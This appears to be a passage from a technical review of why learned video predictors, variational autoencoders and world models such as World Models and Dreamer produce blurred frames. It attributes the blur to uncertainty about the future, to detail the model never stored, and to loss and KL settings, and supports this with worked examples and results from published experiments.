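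The sharpness score measures how strongly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Going from one hypothesis to ten raised this score by 31% and reduced the error of the best hypothesis by 24%. Part of the fall in error is automatic, because the researchers used the true frame to pick the best of ten attempts. This selection can't explain the rise in sharpness, because the sharpness score is averaged over all the hypotheses. At least some of the blur in the single prediction therefore seems to have come from mixing outcomes that the network could separate when it had several outputs. The researchers give no sharpness score for the real frames, so how much blur remained is unclear.

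With several hypotheses, they could also calculate the variance at each pixel as a measure of uncertainty. It was highest around the person's head and shoulders. In another experiment, the network predicted the positions of people's joints in photographs. For all six kinds of joint they compared, from ankles to shoulders, the hypotheses were further apart when the joint was hidden than when it was visible. Both estimates of uncertainty came from comparing several outputs, which a viewer with only one blurred frame cannot do.

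### Blur in the moving parts of a scene

In *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks*, Henaff, Zhao and LeCun (2017) tested a deterministic network on the video game Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to hit a ball at a wall of bricks. The network received four frames and predicted the next four. The paddle became blurrier with each predicted frame, while the static background stayed well defined. This contrast suggests that the blur reflects uncertainty, since the input does not include the player's next moves and the paddle's position therefore becomes less certain over time. A network that was simply bad at generating images would probably blur the whole frame. The evidence is not conclusive, because a static background is also easier to generate, as the network can copy it from its input.

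Their next step gives stronger evidence. They subtracted the deterministic prediction from the true frame and found that the remaining error contained only the movement of the ball and paddle. They trained a second network to compress this error into two numbers, which they gave to the predictor along with the past frames. To generate new futures, they took pairs of numbers from other training examples. The predictor then drew a well-defined paddle that moved differently for each pair. Both versions used squared error, so in this case the extra information about the outcome removed the blur without a change in the loss.

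The ball fits this account less well. It flies in a straight line between bounces, so four frames should usually be enough to predict its next position. The ball probably appears in the error because of the network's limits as well as an uncertain future.

Another of their datasets contains photographs of objects on a table before and after a robot poked them at a random place and angle for a random duration. The deterministic network blurred the object but did not change its location or angle. A viewer could correctly guess that the object's new position was uncertain, but might also wrongly conclude that the object was likely to stay where it was.

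Blur can grow with uncertainty even in a model that does not predict pixels. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) presents DINO-world, a world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. The researchers gave DINO-world the first 8 to 10 frames of a video and then fed its own predictions back in. When they displayed the predicted features as coloured images, the images grew blurrier further into the future, which the researchers connect to growing uncertainty.

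They judged this blur by eye, but they also measured how accuracy fell as predictions reached further ahead. They trained a simple classifier to label the parts of a street scene from DINOv2 features. It scored 68.6 out of 100 with features from the real frame, 64.7 with features predicted about 0.2 seconds ahead, and 55.1 with features predicted about half a second ahead.

DINO-world has no pixel loss or image decoder, so neither can cause its blur. The blur could come from the loss on the features, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones linearly, and so favours a compromise between possible futures. Errors that build up during the rollout could also cause it. One of the two printed examples is a simulation in which objects follow straight and parabolic paths. Their future should be fairly certain, and the model tracked them correctly, but the features still became blurred.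 Baldassarre and colleagues suggest sampling one of the possible futures to improve long predictions.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in weather forecasting. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe a stochastic model that can produce many different forecasts from one starting point. For Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019, individual forecasts were sharp both 1 day and 15 days ahead, and the amount of variation at each spatial scale closely matched the real weather. The average of 50 forecasts was blurred, more so at 15 days than at 1 day, and so was the forecast from the deterministic GraphCast. The spread of GenCast's forecasts was generally in proportion to their errors, which is independent evidence that the blurred average reflected real uncertainty. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, took forecasts from a conventional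 physics-based model, which does not blur, and calculated how much smoothing would minimise the squared error. The best amount increased with the length of the forecast.

### What an average cannot show

These experiments start with a known source of uncertainty, and blur appears where the theory predicts it. Someone inspecting a frame must instead infer the cause from the blur, which is much less reliable.

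A pixel with value 0.5 could show either a wall that is certain to be grey (variance 0) or the average of black and white when both are equally likely (variance 0.25). For values x between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the average of x² is at most the mean m, and the variance is at most m − m² = m(1 − m). This formula gives the exact variance for black-or-white pixels, but the variance of other pixels can be anywhere from zero to m(1 − m).

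If a pixel is pure black or pure white in a true average frame, its value must be certain, because any other possible outcome would have changed the average. For any shade in between, the viewer needs to know something else about the scene to tell whether the value is certain. In Breakout, a viewer knows what a sharp paddle looks like, so a diffuse one stands out. But if a street is certain to be foggy, a perfect prediction of it has no sharp edges, because the real frame is soft too.

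The same ambiguity affects weather forecasts. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, as on a calm day. Price and colleagues report that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts are much too low on average, while those calculated from individual GenCast forecasts have very little bias.

### One car or several

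Ghosts do not show how many objects will appear. The three ghosts in the car park could represent a single car in one of three positions, or three cars that each arrive independently with probability 1/3. If the cars are independent, there is a 30% chance that none arrives and a 26% chance that more than one does. The three cars might also arrive together with probability 1/3 and otherwise stay away. All three cases give the same average frame and the same variance at every pixel.

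The difference matters to someone who needs two particular exits to be clear. The probability that both are clear is 1/3 if there is exactly one car, 4/9 if the cars are independent, and 2/3 if they arrive together. Measuring the ghosts more carefully cannot show which probability is right.

A model that generates complete scenes can represent how different parts of a scene vary together. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a weather model with a loss that scores each location separately, yet its sampled forecasts still captured how the weather at different places varies together. A single averaged frame can't show such patterns because they appear only across multiple samples.

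### Uncertainty that leaves little or no blur

An object with the same colour as its background leaves no trace in the average, however uncertain its position is, because the probability p has no effect in m = b + (c − b)p when b and c are equal. A small difference in colour may also be too little to notice. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a white car with a 1/3 chance of appearing on a black road raises the average brightness by 85 levels. An equally uncertain car whose brightness differs from the road's by only 5% of the full range changes the average by about 4 levels, too little to produce an obvious ghost. A map of the true pixel variance would not solve this problem, because that variance shrinks with the square of the colour difference.

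Rare events are also hard to see. A 2% chance that a person in white will step onto a black road brightens the predicted pixels by only about 5 levels out of 255, so the road looks empty even though a driver should care about this possibility.

The amount of blur therefore depends on colour as well as probability, so visible blur is a poor guide to which uncertainties matter. A bright object that might be in either of two harmless places produces more noticeable blur than a dark one that might be in the way.

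### Different amounts of blur for the same future

Even when the weather is equally predictable, the amount of blur also depends on how the model was trained. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast to predict more steps ahead made its long-range forecasts more accurate but blurrier. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports that smoothing increased noticeably when training moved from two-day to three-day forecasts, while a version trained only on six-hour forecasts stayed relatively sharp.

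A rollout can be sharper than the true average because the network was trained on single steps. It learned to predict the average next state from a real state, but in a rollout its next input is its own prediction. If that prediction is an average of several possible states, the network treats it as one real state, and the result is generally not the average of everything that could happen later.

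In other cases, repeated steps add blur. *HRRRCast* (2025), a study of regional forecasting, compares two deterministic networks. Both gave noticeably blurred forecasts six hours ahead, but the blur was worse in the network that was trained only on one-hour forecasts and had to run six times in a row. The study attributes this to compounding errors. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the networks also have different architectures, but it shows that a viewer cannot compare the uncertainty of two forecasts by comparing their blur.

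Even the ranking of two models by blur can change with how far ahead they predict. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) compares the weather models Aurora and GraphCast. At medium spatial scales, Aurora's forecasts retained more variation than GraphCast's at 1 and 2 days ahead but less at 5 and 10 days. Blur is more informative within one model's output, where a viewer can compare a moving object with the background or an early frame with a later one. Both Rupprecht and colleagues and Henaff and colleagues made this kind of comparison.

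### Model ignorance

An averaged frame also cannot show that the model lacks relevant experience. The training loss corrects the network only in situations that occur in the data, so the network's output on unfamiliar input depends on how it happens to generalise. If every car in the training videos turned left at junctions, the network might draw one sharp car on the left at a new kind of junction where cars can turn either way. An average over the training examples would look the same, so a viewer could not tell from the frame that the junction was new.

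In *Bayesian Prediction of Future Street Scenes through Importance Sampling based Optimization* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele warn that a deterministic model of street scenes can make highly confident predictions that are far from the truth, especially for pedestrians. Their model predicts a label such as "road" or "person" for each pixel, and represents model ignorance and outcome uncertainty separately. To estimate model ignorance, they randomly switch off some of the network's weights and compare the predictions of many such versions. Each version also outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel, and the variance represents outcome uncertainty. More recent work, such as *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), aims to give video generators calibrated estimates of their uncertainty.

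Blur can also appear when the future is certain and the training data are plentiful. Henaff and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in prediction: events that are truly random, facts the model cannot observe, and processes too complex for the model to represent. In the last case, the input may fully determine the next frame, but the network is too limited to predict it. If the network is trained on squared error, it will average over situations it cannot tell apart. A larger network could produce a sharper frame even though the scene is no more predictable.

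## Blur as detail the model never stored

Reconstructions are often blurred even though they involve no prediction, so uncertainty about the future cannot explain every blurred frame. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023) report in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* that variational autoencoders blur both their reconstructions and the new images they generate.

Larger systems have the same problem. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text, stores 4 numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, or one number for every 48 colour values. According to *One-Step Diffusion Model for Image Motion-Deblurring* (2025), its autoencoder cannot accurately reproduce even sharp photographs from a deblurring dataset, mainly because its latent state is so small.

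On this view, much of the blur in decoded frames comes from detail the model failed to keep or draw. The latent state may be too small, the decoder too weak, or the whole model underfitted, meaning it has not fully learned even its training data.

### Images that share a code

A variational autoencoder's encoder maps each image to a distribution over codes, and the distributions for similar images can overlap. A code from the overlap could have come from any of these images, but the decoder has to turn it into a single picture.

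Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, worked out which picture is best under squared error. For a given encoder, it is

g(z) = E[x | z],

the average of all the images that could have produced the code z, weighted by how probable each one is given z. The proof is the same as for future frames, with the code in place of the past frames. The error that remains is the variance of those images, summed over the pixels. The result is again a conditional mean, but the average runs over images with the same code, and the future plays no part in it.

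Suppose a training set contains two images equally often, image A with a lamp on the left and image B with it on the right. The latent state is a single number, and the encoder outputs a mean of −1 for A and +1 for B, with the same standard deviation σ for both. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a code z came from B are e^(2z/σ²) to 1.

If σ = 1, the code at the centre of B's distribution (z = 1) has an 88% chance of coming from B and a 12% chance of coming from A. The best decoder therefore draws the lamp on the right at 88% brightness and a faint copy on the left at 12%. At z = 0 it draws two lamps at half brightness. If the encoder reduces σ to 0.5, the faint copy at z = 1 drops to 0.03%, but the KL penalty for each image rises from 0.5 to 0.82 nats.

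Images with overlapping codes usually differ only slightly, so their average looks soft instead of doubled. *AVAE* (2020) gives the example of a sharp border between two regions of an image, where the code stores the border's position imprecisely. If the border is equally likely to be anywhere within a four-pixel range, the best output replaces it with a gradual ramp four pixels wide.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, using a latent state of only two numbers. They calculated the variance of the images sharing each code and compared it with the decoder's output. The decoded digits were fuzzy where the variance was high and mostly clear where it was low.

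They also proved that adding numbers to the code cannot increase this variance on average. This led them to build a model that draws an image in several steps, each taking a new code and the previous picture as input. It generated sharp pictures of bedrooms with a squared-error pixel loss, which had been difficult for variational autoencoders. But each step also added network layers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a longer code from that of a larger network.

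Some decoders draw a sample instead of outputting an average. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that a diffusion decoder, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, reconstructs images much more faithfully than a decoder trained with squared error, which outputs E[x | z], the average image given the code z. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that each denoising step also relies on an estimate of the average clean image, which is blurry while the noise is strong, and that later steps add the fine detail. Details that the code does not determine can still vary between samples.

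### How the assumed variance decides what to store

An encoder could avoid overlaps by making every code precise, but the KL term charges for precision. The pixel variance σ² that the designer assumes determines whether the improvement in the picture is worth the charge. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, write the loss for an image with D pixel values as

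loss = D log σ + (D / 2σ²) · MSE + KL,

leaving out a constant. For a frame with 12,288 pixel values, suppose that some extra detail in the code would halve the MSE from 0.01 to 0.005. With the usual σ = 1, this lowers the reconstruction part of the loss by 6,144 × 0.005, or about 31 nats. If storing the detail adds more than 31 nats to the KL term, the loss is lower without it, and training favours a blurred reconstruction.

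Designers often adjust the balance by hand, multiplying the KL term by a weight β. Dividing the whole loss by β shows that this is equivalent to assuming a variance of β. (Rybkin and colleagues give the variance as β/2, but their own formulas imply β.)

Their alternative is to learn the variance. The derivative of the loss with respect to σ is D/σ − D · MSE/σ³, which is zero when σ² equals the MSE. Their preferred method, the optimal σ-VAE, therefore sets the variance to the average squared error of the current batch of training images. The reconstruction loss then becomes (D/2) log MSE plus a constant. Halving the MSE now lowers the loss by 6,144 × log 2, or about 4,260 nats, whatever the starting MSE.

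The best picture for a given code is still the average of the images that share it. But the encoder can now use more precise codes, so fewer images share each one.

Rybkin and colleagues first compared fixed and learned variances on photographs of house numbers, using a small autoencoder with 20 latent variables. They scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Like FVD for videos, FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real images.

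| KL weight β | FID |
|---|---|
| 10 | 219.3 |
| 1 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 | 28.3 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 |
| 0.001 | 44.5 |
| Learned variance (equivalent to about 0.006) | 22.3 |

FID scores are poor at large β because the images lose detail. They are also poor at very small β, where the codes hold plenty of detail but no longer follow the prior distribution, so a code drawn from the prior may be unlike any the decoder was trained on. Because FID reflects both problems, it measures stored detail only indirectly.

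They repeated the comparison with larger models and other data:

| Data | Variance fixed at 1 | β tuned by hand | Variance computed from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 186.5 | 61.6 | 60.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 293.7 | 103.0 | 101.4 |
| Robot-arm videos (BAIR) | 35.6 | 34.6 | 34.1 |

For still images, nearly all of the gain comes from dropping the fixed variance of 1, and learning the variance mainly avoids tuning β by hand. For video, the scores with fixed and learned variance barely differ, but the printed examples do. The robot arm had a blurry texture and often vanished towards the end of the sequence with the fixed variance, while details such as the gripper stayed visible with the learned one.

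A separate variance for each pixel worked less well, with an FID of 159.3 for faces and 42.0 for the robot videos. The robot video score was worse than with the fixed variance. Rybkin and colleagues suspect that per-pixel variance leads the network to concentrate on the pixels that are easiest to predict.

### The size of the latent state and the decoder

Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, trained autoencoders on images of 256 by 256 pixels and varied the size of the latent state from 256 to 65,536 numbers. Reconstruction quality closely followed the total count, however the numbers were arranged. Below 4,096 numbers, textures merged and small details disappeared, but the overall structure of the image survived.

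A latent state of 4,096 numbers holds one number for every 48 colour values, the same ratio as in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The autoencoder in World Models keeps one number for every 384 colour values, but its game frames are much simpler than photographs.

Enlarging the decoder helped less than enlarging the latent state. With 4,096 latent numbers, enlarging the decoder from 86 million to 384 million parameters lowered the FID of the reconstructions from 1.6 to 1.3, while doubling the latent state lowered it to 0.8. A larger encoder brought no improvement. Video followed the same pattern, except that a 16-frame clip needed only four to eight times as many latent numbers as a single image, because neighbouring frames are so similar. The training loss in these experiments combined squared error with a loss on learned features, so these results are not for squared error alone.

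*TC-AE* (2026) qualifies the finding that the size of the latent state matters most. Its experiments kept that size fixed and divided the images into smaller patches. Reconstructions improved steadily as the number of patches grew. A blurred reconstruction therefore does not prove that the latent state is too small, since the network may be using it poorly.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also fine-tuned a decoder with an adversarial loss while keeping the encoder frozen. The FID of the reconstructions improved to 0.50, but their PSNR worsened from about 26 to 24 decibels. The codes had not changed, so the added sharpness could not come from extra information about the original image. The decoder filled in plausible texture, and the researchers describe it as partly a generator.

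Designers limit the size of the latent state, even though a larger one could reduce blur, because a second network has to generate or predict it. When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues trained an image generator on their latent states, they got the best results with 2,048 to 4,096 numbers per state, depending on the patch size. Larger states often made the generated images worse. The extra patches in *TC-AE* alone did not improve generation either.

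*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) offers an explanation for why more accurate reconstruction can accompany worse generation. A decoder recovers images most accurately when their codes are far apart. But a generator sometimes produces a code between those of real images, and if the codes are far apart, the result may not resemble any real image. Overlapping codes make this less likely, but they also make reconstructions less accurate.

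World models probably face a similar compromise, because during a rollout the decoder receives codes that the dynamics model predicted. Good reconstructions do not guarantee good imagined frames. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) describes one autoencoder that blurs its reconstructions and generated images equally, and another that reconstructs fairly clearly but still generates blurry images.

### Enlarging video predictors

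Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested whether larger or better-fitted models would predict sharper video. The models are old and their frames are small, but the experiments are still relevant to the cause of blur because the groups improved the models without adding an adversarial or perceptual loss.

Courville, Castrejón and Ballas (2019), in *Improved Conditional VRNNs for Video Prediction*, argued that the blur of variational video predictors is a sign of underfitting. They added recurrent layers, which carry information from frame to frame, to the decoder of a stochastic model of the BAIR robot-arm videos. Going from one layer to six lowered the training loss from 3,237 to 1,279 and the loss on unseen videos from 3,826 to 1,731. Widening the layers lowered the two losses further, to 1,113 and 1,590. The loss on unseen videos would not have fallen if the larger models had merely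 memorised the training videos, so the smaller models had failed to learn patterns present in the data.

The researchers then replaced the single set of latent variables with a hierarchy at several spatial resolutions. Three levels lowered the loss on unseen videos from 1,537 to 1,162, but a fourth raised it to 1,256. The benefit also depended on gradually raising the weight of the KL term and connecting each level directly to the input and to the other levels. Without these techniques, the three-level model had a loss of 1,441 and used only a few of its latent variables.

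They compared their models with SVG, an earlier stochastic predictor, on robot videos and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car:

| Data and model | FVD (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: SVG | 256.6 | 0.061 | 0.816 |
| Robot arm: larger model, one latent level | 149.2 | 0.058 | 0.829 |
| Robot arm: larger model, three levels | 143.4 | 0.055 | 0.822 |
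| Streets: SVG | 1,300.3 | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| Streets: larger model, one latent level | 682.1 | 0.304 | 0.609 |
| Streets: larger model, three levels | 567.5 | 0.264 | 0.628 |

On the robot videos, SVG blurred the places where the arm touched objects and the background that the arm had hidden. The larger models blurred them less. This is only limited evidence that the blur came from detail the model never stored, because contact and hidden background are also sources of uncertainty, and a richer set of latent variables can represent the possible futures better.

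Villegas, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, enlarged a deterministic model as well as a stochastic one, which helps to separate the two effects. They used absolute error at every size. Their data were videos of a robot picking up towels, people performing actions in a room (Human 3.6M) and street scenes from KITTI. The FVD scores were:

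| Data | Deterministic, small | Deterministic, large | Stochastic, small | Stochastic, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 206.5 | 100.0 | 189.9 | 93.7 |
| People | 614.2 | 458.8 | 682.1 | 429.9 |
| Driving | 2,502.7 | 1,159.3 | 2,264.9 | 1,217.3 |

The deterministic model cannot sample different futures, whatever its size, so its improvement must have come from a better fit. People who compared videos from its small and large versions found the large version's more realistic in 90% of cases for towels and about 99% for the other two datasets. FVD and human preference also reflect movement, so neither measures blur alone. But in the examples from the stochastic model, the small version blurred the towels and lost the lane markings on the road, while the large one kept both sharp.

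Enlarging the network did not help every design. When the researchers enlarged a network without recurrent layers, its FVD on the videos of people worsened from 1,078 to 1,321.

Their models also had skip connections, which pass features of the last observed frame directly to the decoder. Detail passed this way does not have to fit into the latent state. Removing the connections made the towel predictions worse, both in FVD and frame by frame. In the driving videos, the connections helped less further into the future, when the car had reached scenery not in the observed frame.

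In the third study, Babaeizadeh, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *FitVid*, improved the fit without adding parameters. Their model has 302 million parameters, about as many as the largest stochastic model of Villegas and colleagues (298 million), but it arranges them differently. It was trained with squared error, which tends to give blurrier frames than absolute error, so the change of loss is unlikely to explain its better results:

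| Data and model | FVD | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboNet: large stochastic model of 2019 | 123.2 | 23.9 | 0.060 |
| RoboNet: FitVid | 62.5 | 28.2 | 0.024 |
| KITTI: large stochastic model of 2019 | 1,217.3 | 15.0 | 0.327 |
| KITTI: FitVid | 884.5 | 17.1 | 0.217 |

RoboNet is a large collection of videos of seven kinds of robot arm pushing objects. On the smaller datasets, FitVid began to overfit, so its predictions for unseen videos became worse as training continued. The researchers corrected this by randomly cropping and altering the training videos. The same changes made the 2019 model worse, raising its FVD on KITTI from 1,613 to 2,052 in their own training runs. This supports the diagnosis that the 2019 model was underfitting, because a model that cannot fit the original videos gains nothing from more varied ones.

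The sharpest FitVid results also show that a model can fit its training data well and still predict the wrong details. In the videos of people, the model predicted detailed, natural movement, but the person gradually turned into someone else. The training set had only five people, and the model was replacing the unfamiliar person with one of them, most visibly in the clothing. Babaeizadeh and colleagues found similar clips in the training data for each prediction. The model had stored the sharp detail from videos of other people.

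### What extra capacity cannot remove

On the uncertainty view, however, a deterministic model of any size still has to predict a single frame. With squared error, a larger network can only bring that prediction closer to the average of the possible frames. In the car park example, extra capacity could sharpen a vague smear into three crisp ghost images, but it could not remove them.

Researchers who blame underfitting accept this point. Courville and colleagues write that deterministic models' predictions approach an average of the possible futures as uncertainty grows, and they use latent variables in their own models for that reason. In the experiments of Villegas and colleagues, the largest stochastic model had a lower FVD than the largest deterministic model on videos of towels and people. Its FVD was higher on driving videos, which they attribute to the mostly predictable movement of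 cars. These differences are small compared with the gains from model size, at least on these datasets and with these models.

Ditria and Drummond (2023) argue in *Long-Term Prediction of Natural Video Sequences with Robust Video Predictors* that predictors should account for uncertainty, because the observed frames may give no sign that, for example, a car is about to suddenly speed up. They trained the same network design on KITTI with two different losses and tested it on driving videos from another dataset. Replacing squared error with a loss that lets the network output an uncertainty for each pixel improved LPIPS from 0.593 to 0.474.

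The experiment was meant to address uncertainty, but the new loss also reduced the MSE of the next predicted frame from 0.0266 to 0.0111. Real unpredictability sets a minimum MSE that no change of loss can lower. That minimum is at most 0.0111 here, so at least 58% of the original network's error was avoidable and came from another source, such as incomplete training or the move to a new dataset.

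## Where averaging takes place in World Models and Dreamer

A decoder trained with squared error learns to output the average of the frames consistent with its input. In World Models and the first three versions of Dreamer, that input includes a posterior latent computed using the frame being reconstructed, so the decoder averages only over details that the latent state doesn't capture.

The frames these systems imagine can still be blurry when the future is uncertain. The posterior latent may omit a detail that the past does not determine, or the prior may produce latent states that lie between those of two possible outcomes.

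### How World Models separates drawing from predicting

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of *World Models*, describes a training procedure with separate stages. The researchers first record the frames and actions from 10,000 games played by an agent that acts at random. They then train a variational autoencoder on single frames, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its loss adds a KL term to the L2 distance between each frame and its reconstruction. The latent state has 32 numbers for the car-racing game and 64 for the Doom-based game with fireballs.

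After the autoencoder is finished, World Models trains a recurrent network on sequences of latent states and actions, without images. The recurrent network is therefore trained without the pixel loss, and its predictions do not affect the decoder. A blurred reconstruction in World Models is an average over frames that share a code, regardless of what came before or after them.

The autoencoder's loss does not include the agent's reward, so a detail's usefulness does not affect whether the code keeps it. In the Doom game, the autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which is irrelevant to the player, but sometimes drew the wrong number of monsters. In the racing game, it lost the road tiles, which earn the agent its points.

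The recurrent network predicts the next latent state as a mixture of five Gaussians, a probability distribution that can have several peaks. Ha and Schmidhuber chose it because some events in the game either happen or don't, such as a monster shooting a fireball. One peak can cover the latent states with a fireball and another those without one. The program draws a sample from the mixture, so it usually gets one outcome or the other rather than their average. A sample may still combine parts of different outcomes, because the mixture does not model correlations between the numbers in the latent state.

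### The temperature experiment

The temperature setting controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the distribution the network learned. Lower temperatures narrow the peaks and shift probability towards the most likely one, usually by dividing the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. If the odds against a fireball are 9 to 1, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 81 to 1, and a temperature of 0.1 makes them 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Raising the temperature to 1.15 lowers them to about 6.8 to 1.

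Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers inside the simulated game at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
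| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The controller gets a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, and in the real game it does slightly worse than an agent that moves at random. At 1.15, the simulation is harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it does best in the real game. The ± figures describe variation between games, not between separately trained controllers, so the ranking of the three highest temperatures is less certain than the poor real-game scores at the two lowest.

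Ha and Schmidhuber did not measure how sharp the frames were, but a low temperature gives no reason to expect blur. The decoder is the same at every temperature, and a sample near the most likely peak decodes into an ordinary picture of a room without fireballs. If a fireball had a 10% chance of appearing, a deterministic predictor trained with squared error would ideally show it as a faint ghost, whereas the low-temperature simulation leaves it out entirely.

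### The loss in Dreamer, versions 1 to 3

PlaNet and Dreamer train the encoder, decoder and dynamics model together, so here the pixel loss could in principle affect predictions. There are three papers to compare. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced the first Dreamer. DreamerV2 followed from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, and DreamerV3 from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Apart from the terms for predicting rewards and the end of an episode, all three losses have the form

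loss = Σₜ [ −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL charge ], with zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).

The frame xₜ appears twice. It is the picture that the decoder has to reproduce, and it is also an input to the encoder q, which supplies the latent state zₜ. The prior p(zₜ | hₜ) does not appear in the pixel term and learns only through the KL charge. The charge differs between versions:

| Version | Random part of the latent state | KL charge |
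|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 30 Gaussian numbers | max(3, KL) |
| DreamerV2 | 32 variables with 32 possible values each | 0.1 × KL for Atari games, 1 × KL for simulated robots |
| DreamerV3 | Variables with a fixed set of possible values | max(1, KL) for the prior + 0.1 × max(1, KL) for the encoder |

The "max" keeps the KL loss constant while the KL divergence is below a threshold, known as free nats or free bits, so the model can store a little more information in the latent state without increasing this loss.

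In DreamerV2, the KL divergence can shrink because the prior predicts better or because the encoder stores less. Hafner and colleagues mainly wanted better predictions, so they apply 80% of the KL term's training signal to the prior and 20% to the encoder, a technique they call KL balancing. DreamerV3 does the same with a separate loss for each network.

"Observation overshooting", a different design that Hafner and colleagues discuss in the PlaNet paper, would have brought back the average over futures. In this design, the decoder also draws frames from latent states predicted several steps ahead, and a pixel loss compares them with the real frames. Hafner and colleagues say this typically takes too much computation for images. It would probably also have caused blur. A latent state predicted without the frame cannot identify which future occurred, and a frame drawn at random from the possible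 futures has twice the expected squared error of the average frame. Training would therefore push every sample towards the same averaged picture.

### When a detail is worth storing

If the posterior latent omits a detail, the decoder can infer it only from the summary hₜ, which contains no information from the current frame. The output that minimizes squared error is then the average of all the possibilities consistent with the past. In this case Dreamer's pixel loss does average over futures, but only for details missing from the latent state. The blur would appear in reconstructions as well as in imagined frames.

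Whether the model omits a detail depends on how much storing it would reduce the pixel loss and how much it would add to the KL divergence. In the earlier example, a white 16-pixel car in a greyscale frame leaves by one of three equally likely exits. With unit variance, the pixel loss is half the squared error, so drawing three faint cars gives a loss of 10.67 / 2, or 5.33 nats, and drawing one solid car at the right exit gives a loss of zero. Encoding the right exit means specifying one of three outcomes, each with a prior probability of 1/3, which adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the KL divergence. Storing the exit therefore lowers the total loss by 4.23 nats, so a well-trained model draws one car.

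If the object is a single pixel only 0.3 brighter than the background instead of a car, encoding its position still adds 1.10 nats to the loss but reduces the reconstruction term by only 0.03. The total loss is therefore lower if the model leaves the position out and brightens all three possible places by 0.1.

More generally, if an object covers n pixels with contrast c and is equally likely to be in any of k places that do not overlap, storing its position saves

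½ n c² (1 − 1/k) nats

and costs ln k. With three places, the saving exceeds the cost when nc² is above 3.3. Four white pixels are enough, but an object with a contrast of 0.3 needs 37. In a colour image, a white or grey object changes three values per pixel, which triples the saving.

Storing a detail adds less to the KL loss when the model can predict it well. If the car has already begun to turn and the prior gives the correct exit a probability of 99%, storing the exit adds only 0.01 nats. A detail stored once can also reduce the reconstruction loss in many frames, because the summary hₜ can carry it forward. The first two versions of Dreamer train on sequences of 50 frames, and if the faint pixel stays where it is, the reduction offsets the 1.10 nats after 37 frames. The model is therefore most likely to lose details that are small, faint and constantly moving in unpredictable ways.

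World Models has neither advantage. Its autoencoder compares each frame's code with a fixed prior, so it incurs a penalty for encoding an object's position in every frame, even when the position is completely predictable.

### How the KL weight and free bits change the result

The settings in the different versions of Dreamer change the cost of storing a position but not the saving. For an object in one of three places, with the same pixel loss throughout, the costs to the encoder are:

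| Setting | Cost of storing the position, in nats | Faint pixel (saves 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight of 1, no allowance | 1.10 | averaged |
| Dreamer, allowance unused | 0 | stored |
| Dreamer, allowance used up | 1.10 | averaged |
| DreamerV2, simulated robots | 0.22 | averaged |
| DreamerV2, Atari games | 0.02 | stored |
| DreamerV3, allowance unused | 0.01 | stored |
| DreamerV3, allowance used up | 0.11 | averaged |

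The DreamerV2 figures include KL balancing, which applies only a fifth of the KL penalty to the encoder. DreamerV3 exempts the first nat, so if nothing else has used that allowance, the encoder's penalty is a tenth of the remaining 0.10 nats. In every row, storing the white car's exit lowers the total loss.

The free allowance covers the whole latent state at each time step. Three nats can distinguish about 20 equally likely possibilities, and one nat can distinguish fewer than three. A faint object may therefore be clear in a quiet scene but blurred in a busy one, where other unpredicted details have used up the allowance.

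The DreamerV3 paper explains that earlier world models needed a different KL weight for each kind of environment. Three-dimensional scenes contain a lot of detail that the agent does not need, and a strong KL penalty helps to simplify the model's representation of them. In games with static backgrounds, a single pixel may matter, so the penalty needs to be weak. Hafner and colleagues report that combining free bits with a small weight on the encoder's loss works for both.

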